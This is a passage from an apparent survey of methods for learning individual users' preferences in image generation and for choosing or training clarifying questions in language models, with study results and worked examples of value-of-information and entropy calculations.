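Maerten and colleagues tested personalised scoring of images with PAMELA, their dataset of about 70,000 ratings. It covers 5,077 images from the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana, of which 1,977 are artworks and 3,100 are in photographic styles. Participants saw one image at a time and moved a slider between "bad" and "excellent". The average participant rated 365 images. Fifteen people rated each image, so the researchers could separate differences in taste from differences between images.

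The model receives the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the user's demographic details and a learned vector for the user. It predicts the slider rating and is trained to minimise the squared error. To match a new user with similar training users, the model averages numerical representations of 15 images the new user has rated, weighting higher-rated images more heavily. It then finds the five training users whose averages are closest and blends their vectors.

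For 27 people who were not in the training data, the model ranked pairs of images correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Many of the errors involved images that the person had rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues excluded these near-ties, their model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, and its lead over HPSv3 widened slightly.

They also tested pairs on which users disagreed, where a score that ignores the user should do no better than chance. The model was right 61.4% of the time for people in the training data and 55.2% of the time for new people. It therefore predicts some individual differences, but for new people it is only slightly better than chance on the pairs where personalisation matters most.

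### How much comes from knowing the user

The two-point lead over HPSv3 has at least two possible sources. Maerten and colleagues' model uses information about the user, but it also trained on ratings of the same kind of images it was tested on, from the same generators and rating platform. HPSv3 had neither advantage. The researchers retrained their model without some of its inputs, which partly separates the two explanations. The accuracies below are averages over PAMELA and the two older datasets of artworks and photographs, so they are higher than the figures for PAMELA alone.

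| Model | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without the user's vector | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Without demographic details | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Without the image description | 73.3% | 68.7% |

The vector improved predictions by about two points for people who had already rated hundreds of images, but the model did better without it for new people. The vector is the only part of the model that uses a new person's 15 ratings, so on average those ratings made the predictions worse. Demographic details improved predictions for new people slightly, and the description of the image, which contains no information about the user, improved them most.

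Accuracy on PAMELA also did not rise steadily with the number of ratings. With five similar training users, it was 63.7% from 5 ratings, 63.8% from 10, 66.3% from 15, and 65.1% from both 20 and 25. More information about a person should not make predictions worse, so part of the peak at 15 is probably chance. Maerten and colleagues report that peak as their main result. With 5 or 10 ratings, this version of the model does no better than HPSv3.

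When the researchers blanked out the user information and compared the predictions with average ratings, their model beat HPSv3 by only 68.0% to 67.7%. We might expect a larger lead if familiarity with the images explained the whole gain. But blanking out an input that a model has learned to use is different from training without it, and none of the ablations left out both the vector and the demographic details. I still think most of the gain for new users probably comes from sources other than their own ratings, but confirming this would require a model trained without either input.

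The six participants in the user study were in the training data, so the study tests personalisation for users the model already has plenty of data on. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator rendered them and the reward model picked the best. Participants then compared the results without knowing how each image was made. The scores below are Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

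| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the participant's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Original prompt, not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |

Images made for the participant would beat the originals about 57% of the time, a 49-point improvement. Images made for somebody else improve on the originals by 22 points, so a little under half of the gain doesn't depend on knowing the viewer. The remaining 27 points correspond to winning about 54% of comparisons against images made for another person, so individual taste has a real but modest effect, even after hundreds of ratings.

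### Learning while the user chooses

Past ratings are weak evidence of what a user wants from the current request. A system can learn about that request by showing candidates, letting the user pick, and using the picks to decide what to show next. Preferential Bayesian optimisation is the classic way to do this. It treats the user's satisfaction as an unknown function $f$ of adjustable settings, and assumes that similar settings give similar satisfaction. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible functions, expresses this assumption and provides an estimate of satisfaction, with its uncertainty, for every combination of settings.

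If the user picks option $w$ out of $K$, the method updates its beliefs with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{f_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

The estimate rises near the chosen setting, falls near the rejected ones and hardly changes far away from them. A common rule for picking the next setting $s$ is expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(s) - f^*,\, 0)\big]$$

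where $f^*$ is the satisfaction from the best setting so far. Suppose the method expects one setting to be 0.2 better than the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It expects another only to equal the current best, but with a standard deviation of 1. Their expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.40, so the method tries the uncertain one. If it disappoints, the user has looked at one bad image and can keep the previous favourite.

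*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called MultiBO for users who have come close to the image they want but cannot get closer with words. MultiBO adjusts only a small set of numbers, because searching over all the pixels would take far too many choices. These numbers shift, stretch, rotate and bend the generator's internal feature maps during the first fifth of the denoising steps. In each of 50 rounds, the user sees four images and picks the closest, or several if they seem equally good. The next four settings lie between the best one so far and the one with the highest expected improvement, with some random variation.

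For the experiments, a person chose a target image and a starting image that resembled it, then steered from one towards the other. Afterwards 30 volunteers judged which methods had come closest to the target. MultiBO had a win rate of 70.8%, ahead of 31.8% for the same search with an automatic measure of similarity to the target in place of the person. Rajagopalan and colleagues also ran their search with population scores making the choices:

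| Who or what chose | Similarity to target (higher is closer) | Perceptual difference (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.936 | 0.550 |
| PickScore | 0.888 | 0.641 |
| HPSv2 | 0.882 | 0.647 |
| ImageReward | 0.879 | 0.647 |

The population scores had no information about the target, so they were almost certain to do worse. The comparison is still useful because the generator and the search were the same, so the gap measures how much is lost by relying on general preferences instead of one person's intent. A person with only a vague wish would probably gain less from a score fitted to them than a person with a target to look at.

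The perceptual difference at the end depended on the number of images per round. It was 0.68 with two images, 0.55 with four, 0.54 with six and 0.64 with ten. Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute the rise at ten to less reliable choices when people have too many options. Even with four images per round, the user has to look at 200 images and wait after every round.

### Rewriting the prompt from choices

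Searching over prompts can take fewer rounds, because changing a few words can change the whole picture. The method in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) shows the user two images at a time and uses their choices to find a better prompt, but it selects prompts from a fixed list. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) removed this restriction by having a language model write new prompts during the session.

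The APPO system starts from a short prompt that names the main objects. A language model expands it into nine prompts in different styles, and the user selects the images they like without seeing the wording. If they select two, APPO keeps those two prompts for the next round. It writes three more by comparing the selected prompts with the rejected ones and moving the rejected ones towards what the user seems to like. The last four combine and vary the favourites. If the three adjusted prompts are very similar to the favourites, APPO makes bigger changes to the last four. Finally, it checks for missing objects from the original request and puts them back.

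Li and colleagues compared APPO with three alternatives: a prompt editor, a system that takes written feedback and a system that asks clarifying questions. Sixteen people used each of the four systems twice, once to reproduce a target image and once to make an image of their own idea. With APPO, they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for the prompt editor. They also spent less time with APPO than with any of the alternatives and reported less mental effort, but they felt less able to express themselves.

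Some of APPO's advantage over clarifying questions may come from showing a wider range of images, because APPO deliberately varied its prompts, while the nine images in the clarifying-questions condition came from paraphrases of a single prompt. The recorded times also leave out the roughly 20 seconds it took to generate each set of nine, a wait that matters more for a method that relies on users seeing new images. The participants were all between 24 and 28, so we cannot tell from this study how older users would find the task.

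### Learning across sessions

MultiBO and APPO start from scratch with each new user, although earlier users' choices could make a useful prior. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study this possibility for a tutoring chatbot. The chatbot can answer in six styles, including a rigorous proof, a worked example and a series of guiding questions. A student asks 24 questions and chooses between two answers to each. The best style can depend on the question as well as the student.

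The CODuel method fits a mixture of preference patterns to completed sessions and uses it as the prior for the next student. Each choice that student makes then updates the probabilities, as in the example of ornate and minimal taste. CODuel sometimes shows a pair that looks slightly worse for the current question if the student's choice would improve its results on later ones. It uses the population prior only while that prior predicts earlier students' choices better than models learned separately for each student.

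Puech and colleagues measure regret, which is how far the two displayed answers fall short of the student's best available answer, added up over all questions. Some regret is unavoidable because the chatbot must always show two different styles. In three groups of new students, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that random pairs would cause. The same kind of learning without a population prior removed 27% to 30%. Showing every student the one pair that had worked best during development removed 5% to 22%. The best fixed pair for each student, chosen in hindsight, would have removed 66% to 76%.

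The prior helped more as sessions accumulated. Regret per student was 14% to 16% lower with the prior than without it in the first quarter of the 350 sessions, and 27% to 31% lower in the last quarter. However, in a simulation where users had no preferences in common, using the prior without checking its predictions raised regret by 13%. The check prevented nearly all of this increase.

A language model played all the students, following written profiles that gave each one definite preferences. The profiles therefore largely determine how much personalisation can help, and the percentages may not hold for real classes. As a check, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons. The simulated students' choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. Puech and colleagues also warn that the style a student prefers may not be the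 one that teaches best.

### What choices cannot reveal

A choice compares only the options on display, so it rarely reveals that something is missing from all of them. Two of the 32 APPO trials ended without a satisfactory image. In one, the participant wanted Jörmungandr, the sea serpent of Norse myth, but could not recall the name and described a big creature with a long, coiled body, sharp teeth and scary eyes. APPO showed several kinds of fantasy creature but never the right one. Ten rounds of nine images can show at most 90 creatures, whereas a user who remembers the name can just type it.

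Missing facts are at least as hard to recover. If a birthday card needs a particular child's name, no number of choices between colour schemes will supply it. Likewise, choosing between a tutor's answers won't reveal what the student has misunderstood if none of the answers addresses it. Li and colleagues assume that users can name the essential objects at the start, but acknowledge that this may not hold for something like a web page with many components.

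Choices also don't show why a user prefers an image. In the other failed trial, the participant selected several images because each contained a feature they hoped to combine later. Those images also contained unwanted features, and APPO could not identify which features had led to the selection. Showing images that differ in only one respect would make the reason clearer but would take more rounds. Inferring what users want is even harder if their wishes change along the way, because their earlier selections then point towards an image they no longer want. Li and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight.

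The early candidates limit what a system can learn later. If the first nine robots are all humanoid, the user can pick the rustiest one, and the following rounds may offer rustier humanoids but never a farm machine. In simulated tests, APPO without its new variations got stuck after six to eight rounds and improved on simple paraphrasing by only 9.4%, compared with 19.6% for the full system. The space a system searches also limits what it can produce. MultiBO can reshape and move what is already in the picture much more easily than it can add a new idea, and it stalls when all four images seem equally good or equally bad. Li and colleagues propose letting users read and edit the prompt in such cases, since describing a problem that is easy to put into words is faster than solving it by choosing images.

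## Choosing questions to ask before generating

A direct question can reveal facts that choosing between images cannot, such as the name to put on a birthday card. But most users will answer only a few questions, so the system needs a way to pick the ones whose answers would improve the result most.

### The value of an answer

Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let $b(\theta)$ be the system's belief that the user has intent $\theta$, and let $U(\theta, a)$ be the utility of output $a$ to a user with that intent. If the system generates immediately, the best it can expect is

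$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

Each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$ would change the belief to some $b_y$, and the system could then pick the best output for that new belief. The value of the question is the average result after asking minus the result without asking:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a harbour, and the system estimates a 70% chance that they want a watercolour and a 30% chance that they want a photograph. Producing the right style has a utility of 1, and producing the wrong one has a utility of 0. Without asking, the system should produce a watercolour, which has an expected utility of 0.7. If the user truthfully says which they want, the system always produces the right style and the utility is 1, so the answer raises expected utility by 0.3.

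A question is worth less if the answer is unreliable. If users click the wrong option 10% of the time, the system picks the right style 90% of the time and the question is worth 0.2. If they click the wrong option 30% of the time, the question is worth nothing. After a user clicks "photograph", the two styles are then equally likely, so the system does just as well by painting a watercolour anyway. In general, a question has no value if the same output would be best whatever the user replied.

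Asking is also less valuable when a good compromise exists. If a painterly photograph were worth 0.8 to both kinds of user, the system could get 0.8 without asking, and the answer would add only 0.2.

Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty $c$ from the value of each question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if none is positive. With $c = 0.1$, the question about the harbour is worth asking. If the picture were for a book cover and a match were worth ten times as much, the answer would be worth 3, which could justify a much more tedious question.

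### Entropy

Many systems choose questions by how uncertain the answer is. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which for options with probabilities $p_i$ is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0 bits, and the choice between watercolour and photograph has 0.88 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer lowers the entropy of the system's belief.

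Entropy doesn't measure how much the answer matters. Suppose the harbour picture also includes a tree, which is equally likely to be an oak or a willow, and the right tree is worth 0.1. The tree has higher entropy than the style, at 1 bit, so a system that only reduces uncertainty asks about the tree first. Asking about the tree has a value of information of 0.05, compared with 0.3 for the style, so a system that uses value of information asks about the style first.

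Developers still use entropy because it requires only probabilities, whereas value of information also requires a utility for every combination of intent and output. *CLAIM* (2026), a recent example for text, has several language models answer a query before and after a simulated reply to each candidate question. It groups their answers by meaning and selects the question that most reduces the entropy of the groups. This entropy does not reflect whether the differences between groups are trivial or dangerous.

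A system can make entropy more relevant to its decision by carefully choosing which uncertainty to measure. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that recommends investment portfolios and measures uncertainty about how the user would rank them. Uncertainty about a preference therefore adds nothing to the entropy if that preference would not change the ranking. However, uncertainty about the order of the two worst portfolios counts as much as uncertainty about the order of the two best. They tested the system only on simulated investors.

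### Leaving the choice to a language model

A simpler approach is to skip the calculation and tell a language model to ask whatever would be most informative. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and tried three types of question:

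- made-up examples for the user to judge, such as an invented article on fusion cuisine
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health
- open-ended questions, such as what the user's hobbies are and why they like them

The experiments covered three domains: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Each of the 388 participants used one method in one domain for up to five minutes, then judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 addresses as test cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. The score was the increase in the probability it gave to the person's real answers, with extra credit for methods that achieved the increase sooner.

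The main alternative was for people to write a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles, two other methods had people label real examples from a news collection. The researchers registered their comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In the version published in 2025, open-ended questions significantly outperformed every alternative for articles and email addresses, but only matched the written paragraphs for moral judgments. The 2023 version was more cautious, reporting that GATE methods beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when speed counted.

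Part of GATE's advantage comes from speed. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared only the predictions made after the full five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but fewer of the differences were significant. Its predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, so a user who stops answering early may lose little.

People rated GATE as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. Those who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. After seeing the test cases, they lowered their average rating of their coverage on a seven-point scale from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral judgments. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

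These results depend on the model that interprets the answers as well as on the questions. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, open-ended questions remained best for articles but not for email addresses. In one conversation, GPT-4 had asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and the user said no. GPT-4o concluded that the user would reject "user@domain.edu", which the user had accepted. The researchers treat the reply as a noisy answer, but the user may have meant that a full stop is optional. In that case, the reply was consistent with the user's choice and GPT-4o misread it.

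Without an explicit measure of uncertainty, a model can also keep asking about something that no longer matters. Mixtral, an open model, spent more than ten turns on one user's love of post-apocalyptic fiction. When the user asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. Even so, Mixtral's predictions were comparable to GPT-4's overall.

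### Comparing possible solutions

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* that language models are better at producing solutions than at thinking of questions that tell those solutions apart. Their method therefore has the model write a sample of possible solutions and several candidate questions. The method then works out which answer to each question fits each solution, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly.

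One example is a request for a function that searches for an item in a list. Suppose the model writes four programs. One returns true or false. Two return the item's position, but when the item is missing, one of these returns "None" and the other stops with an error. The fourth returns a list of all matching positions. The system could ask what the function should return for an item that is in the list. The two position programs would give the same answer, so this question yields 1.5 bits of information. Asking about a missing item yields 2 bits, because all four programs behave differently. The system can find out that the second question is better by running the programs.

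Kobalczyk and colleagues used 48 programming problems and four language models to test whether choosing questions by information gain improves the generated programs. Each question was a test case. The system either proposed a result for the user to confirm or supplied an input and asked for the correct output. After four questions, the programs were more accurate with this method than when the system used the model's first suggestion. Asking for an output was more informative than asking for a yes or no, but would be harder for a person to answer.

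The researchers got each answer by running a reference program instead of asking people, so every reply was correct and took no effort. Some of the improvement may also have nothing to do with intent, because worked examples can help a model solve a problem that was already clear. The results therefore show that the method picks informative tests, but not how much it would help a programmer who has to work out the expected outputs.

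In a guessing game with 15 target animals, the method again beat a model that chose its own questions, even when that model could compare five candidate questions before picking one. The method worked better when it treated all the sampled animals as equally likely than when it weighted them by the language model's probabilities. Those probabilities reflect what is typical, which can be a poor starting guess about a particular user, as can a population average.

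In both experiments, the explicit calculation had a smaller advantage over unaided questioning for the stronger models. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the calculation may add less today. Kobalczyk and colleagues also propose training a model on the selected questions so that it could learn to ask them without the calculation.

### Estimating value in practice

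To calculate value of information for open-ended work, a system has to estimate every term in the formula. Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate the probability of each possible intent, then to re-estimate those probabilities for each possible reply to a question. To keep this manageable, they allow only questions with a fixed set of answers and consider one question at a time. Because the possible outputs are endless, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) writes a single response based on its current beliefs. It estimates how good that response would be under each interpretation of the request and takes the weighted average as the value of answering now.

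Dong and colleagues tested their agent on a guessing game in which a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both cases. An agent that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence treats the two alike, but theirs asked for several more rounds when the task was a diagnosis. Across this game, flight recommendations and online shopping, their agent matched or beat the best of several tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

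The agent did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 on the guessing game, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the agent would have stopped before the penalties outweighed the benefit of asking, so it probably overestimated what it would learn. The researchers found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, which would lead to the same overestimation in diagnosis, where mistakes are more serious.

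The formula also assumes that the system makes the best possible use of every answer. An ideal decision-maker can ignore an unhelpful answer, so a question that takes no time or effort never lowers its expected utility. But a real generator can misuse an answer, for example by producing a photograph of a framed painting when the user says the harbour should be a watercolour. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore defines a question's residual value as the expected utility of asking it minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue as it otherwise would, which may include asking questions later. This value can be negative even if the question takes no time or effort.

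### Belief graphs for images

Hahn and colleagues combined uncertainty and importance for image generation in 2024. Each object and attribute in their belief graph has an importance score as well as probabilities, so the cuisine of a breakfast can matter more than the wood of the table. One version of their prototype multiplied importance by entropy and asked about the item with the highest product. A second gave a language model the belief graph and the conversation and had it write the question. A third gave the model only the conversation and some principles for choosing questions, such as avoiding repetition and keeping questions easy to answer.

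The third version, the model without the graph, did best on almost every automatic measure. On DesignBench, a set of 30 artistic and design scenes, images generated without questions scored 0.35 on an automatic check against the full description. After 15 turns with a simulated user, the scores were 0.69 for the calculated questions, 0.86 for the model with the graph and 0.96 for the model without it. Human raters favored the third version less consistently, and on the other two datasets they chose images from the model with the graph as closest in content slightly more often.

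Weighting uncertainty by importance may still be a good idea. The first version relied on the language model's estimates, which were sometimes wrong. For example, it asked whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. The third version could also ask for several details at once, such as whether the cake was on a plate or a stand, and its colour and shape. Such questions gather more information per turn but are harder for a person to answer, which made no difference to the simulated user.

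### Adaptive Prompt Elicitation

Adaptive Prompt Elicitation (APE), the system by Wen and colleagues that showed a hiker four ideas for an app icon, uses a similar rule but asks its questions with pictures. It works in a loop:

1. A language model turns the request into a list of settled features, such as "subject: mountain".
2. The model suggests other features that might matter, given what is on the list. For a portrait, it might suggest facial expression or the direction of the gaze.
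3. It writes a sample of complete intents that fit the list. If five out of ten have a muted palette, three a warm one and two a neon one, the estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. The system scores each open feature by its entropy multiplied by a weight for its importance, and asks about the feature with the highest score.
5. It generates one image per option, keeping the random seed and other settings fixed so that the images differ mainly in the feature in question. The user clicks one or chooses "Other" and types an answer.
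6. The answer goes on the list, and the model writes new intents that fit it.

When the user asks for the final image, a language model first writes guidelines for prompting the particular generator. It then follows them to turn the list into a prompt.

The score in step 4 for a feature $v$ with weight $\alpha_v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = -\alpha_v \sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose the palette has the probabilities above and a weight of 0.4. Its entropy is 1.49 bits, so its score is 0.59. The subject has a weight of 1, but the system is already 90% sure of it. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy and score are both 0.47. APE therefore asks about the palette first, even though a mistake about the subject would be worse.

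Value of information gives the same order here. If the weights are the utilities of getting each feature right, asking about the palette is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and asking about the subject is worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. But the two rules can give different orders, because entropy grows with the number of options. Suppose the background has five equally likely options and a weight of 0.45, while the subject has two options with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a weight of 1. APE scores the background at 1.04 and the subject at 0.97, so it asks about the background first. The values of information are 0.36 for the background and 0.40 for the subject, so the subject should come first.

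The score also treats all wrong options as equally bad. It counts cream, ivory and off-white as three distinct palettes, although few users would mind getting one instead of another. And it measures only what an answer reveals about the feature the question asks about, not about other features. Learning that the subject is a nightclub would make a neon palette much more likely, but this doesn't raise the subject's score.

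### APE with simulated users

Wen and colleagues tested APE on DesignBench and on 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench. A language model simulated the user and answered up to 15 questions. For the professional tasks, this model was given the full prompt that had produced the reference images, so the targets were images this kind of generator could produce.

APE was compared with the original short prompt, with automatic rewriting without questions, and with a language model that chose its own questions. The table shows how similar the generated images were to the reference images on the professional tasks, as measured by the image model DINOv2.

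| Task | Original prompt | Rewriting, no questions | Model's own questions | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 tasks | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.596 | 0.613 |
| Interior design | 0.362 | 0.619 | 0.622 | 0.671 |
| Painting | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.451 | 0.456 |
| Landmark building | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.845 |
| Business card | 0.474 | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.499 |

Across all tasks, rewriting alone accounts for about 30% of APE's improvement over the original prompt, and asking questions accounts for the rest. In interior design, rewriting accounted for more than four-fifths of the gain, raising similarity from 0.362 to 0.619, while APE's questions added only 0.052. A short request for a room omits many details that a language model can apparently fill in plausibly. For paintings, rewriting slightly lowered similarity, and all of the gain came from asking questions.

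The size of these shares depends on the measure. On DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgments, interior design scored 0.576 with the original prompt, 0.634 with rewriting and 0.707 with APE, so rewriting accounts for less than half of the gain. The differences between categories are also uncertain, because there were only 29 tasks across nine categories.

APE's formula for choosing questions seems to matter less than asking questions at all. Its overall lead over a model that chose its own questions was 0.017, much smaller than the reported margins of error of about 0.14. For business cards, the model's own questions did better. However, APE reached a given level of similarity in fewer rounds, so the formula may save users some effort even if the final images are about as close.

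On DesignBench, all four methods scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on DINOv2. This difference between methods is much smaller than the one Hahn and colleagues found on the same scenes with a different generator and measure. Questions can uncover many missing details without making the final image look much more like the target, since the generator still has to draw those details.

### APE with people

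Wen and colleagues also recruited 128 people to make an image of their own idea, such as an ideal room or a poster for a party. Half used APE, and half wrote and edited their own prompts. Both groups had up to 15 minutes. They then rated how well the system had helped them get what they wanted, on four scales with a combined maximum of 28. The average score was 21.8 with APE, 19.8% higher than the 18.2 with manual prompting.

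This is good evidence that people felt the system understood them better. But besides the match between image and intent, the questionnaire covered whether the system had helped users provide the right input, clarify what they wanted and think of a wider range of images. A system that asks questions could score well on these even if its images were no closer to what people had in mind.

The study also compared against manual prompting rather than a population preference score. Participants saw no images selected by a reward model or generated from an automatically rewritten prompt. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement required the user's answers, and how much a good guess from other people's preferences would have achieved. This gap is serious because rewriting had a large effect on interior design, one of the study's eight tasks.

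People who used APE generated 4.9 images on average before they were satisfied, compared with 8.1 for those who wrote prompts. The 4.9 excludes the images APE made to illustrate its options. Participants answered about 10 or 11 questions each, with an image for every option, so APE probably generated more images overall. Some participants found APE slow.

The groups did not differ significantly on a standard workload questionnaire covering mental demand, effort, frustration and three other aspects. Wen and colleagues conclude that APE imposes no additional burden, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that the workloads were equal. The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference about 80% of the time, and the correction for multiple comparisons reduced that chance further, so it could easily have missed a small increase in effort. To support a claim of equal workload, the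 researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then show that the real one is smaller.

Participants rated 53% of APE's questions as useful, though some of the others may still have ruled something out. A few people wanted to skip questions or go back and change an answer. Participants chose "Other" in under 5% of their replies, perhaps because the options usually covered what they wanted or because clicking a picture was easier than typing. In the second case, the options may have shaped their answers.

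The questions also helped some people discover what they wanted. One participant had not thought about lighting until APE asked, then found they had a definite preference. Another began with a 21-word description of a bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds of images, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the bed. The formulas for information and value assume the user knew these preferences all along, but in cases like this the user seems to have formed at least some of them while answering.

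## Training a model to ask useful questions

Prompts and formulas can improve a language model's questions without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to ask better questions, but ordinary preference training tends to favour answering immediately, so they need a different reward.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

Developers typically collect preferences for a chatbot by showing annotators a conversation and asking them to rank several candidates for the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that annotators cannot easily judge a clarifying question this way, because its benefit appears only after the user has answered it. A complete reply that guesses what the user meant looks more helpful than the question.

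In the harbour example, 70% of users want a watercolour and 30% want a photograph. If annotators with the same tastes compare a finished watercolour with the question "Watercolour or photograph?", the picture is exactly right for 70% of them, and some of the others may still prefer a picture to a question. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the picture higher, so training makes such questions rarer, even though asking would have given everyone the right style with one click.

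*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) looked for this bias in UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences that developers use for training. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Weaker replies may simply contain more questions, so these figures alone don't show that the questions lowered the ratings.

The training experiments provide more direct evidence. The researchers trained the open model Mistral 7B on these preferences with DPO and saved ten versions during training. As training went on, the model's clarifying questions coincided less with the points where people had asked them (a correlation of −0.78). Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations had shown no such trend. Other models, trained on preferences from real people, also moved further from human practice.

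Telling a model to ask more questions does not solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to clarify where necessary, clarifying questions rose from none to about 1% of its replies, but their placement matched no better than chance the places where people asked. Chat logs also suggest that frequency is a poor target. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* that AI assistants sought clarification in 2% of their turns, and users corrected them in 18% of theirs. In a dataset where a person played the assistant, the assistant also sought clarification in 2% of turns, but users made corrections in only 3% of theirs. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose.

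### Scoring a question by what follows

The solution is to score a question only after the conversation has continued. Training requires far more conversations than real users could provide, so simulated users answer the questions.

Zhang and colleagues simulate users who interpret the same request differently. Each user answers the model's clarifying question, and the model then replies to each of them. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. In the harbour example, the question would score 100% and the immediate watercolour 70%. Ties go to the immediate answer, which discourages needless questions. On short factual queries, this training improved the match between the model's answers and the expected ones by 4% to 5% over training on single replies.

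In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues had earlier trained a model to ask users questions about their open-ended requests, building on the GATE method of Li, Tamkin and colleagues. GPT-4 receives a request and an invented persona, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn, and writes an ideal reply for that person. Mixtral plays the persona. Mistral 7B, the model being trained, receives only the request and has to ask questions.

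The reward for a conversation $s$ about a task $t$ is the log-probability that the original Mistral model assigns to the ideal reply $g$:

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

If a question reveals that the user is vegetarian, for example, a vegetarian recipe becomes more likely. For each pair of task and persona, the system simulates ten conversations of up to three questions and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then fine-tunes the original model on the selected conversations and uses the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch.

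Training on the questions alone made the model lose the ability to answer, so it kept asking questions. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own final replies. Using GPT-4's ideal replies instead taught the model to invent facts about the persona, because those replies used facts that had never come up in the conversation.

After two rounds of training, the model gave replies that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Better questions seem to explain only part of this. When the original model answered using the trained model's conversations, it beat its own usual replies at most 57% of the time, and the advantage disappeared after a third round of training. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to use the answers. The win rate was lower, at 65% and 62%, when other language models played the user, and the researchers did not test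 the system with people.

*CollabLLM* extends the reward to whole conversations and includes a price for length. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by the average value of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + J\big]$$

Here $S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the conversation, $\lambda$ is the penalty per token, and $J$ is a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. GPT-4o-mini simulates a user with a hidden goal, usually for two turns ahead.

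In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked which method the user preferred and how the program should handle errors. A judge that scored single replies rated the code as more helpful. A measure of immediate success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the questions contained no code. Only the reward that accounted for later turns strongly favoured the questions.

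In a separate reading-comprehension test, the trained model asked a clarifying question for 53% of ambiguous queries, up from 16% before training. But it also did so for 28% of clear queries, up from 10%. The reward for interactivity may have contributed to the increase on clear queries, because it can reward a question even when the answer does not improve the result.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

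### Hiding facts and rewarding their recovery

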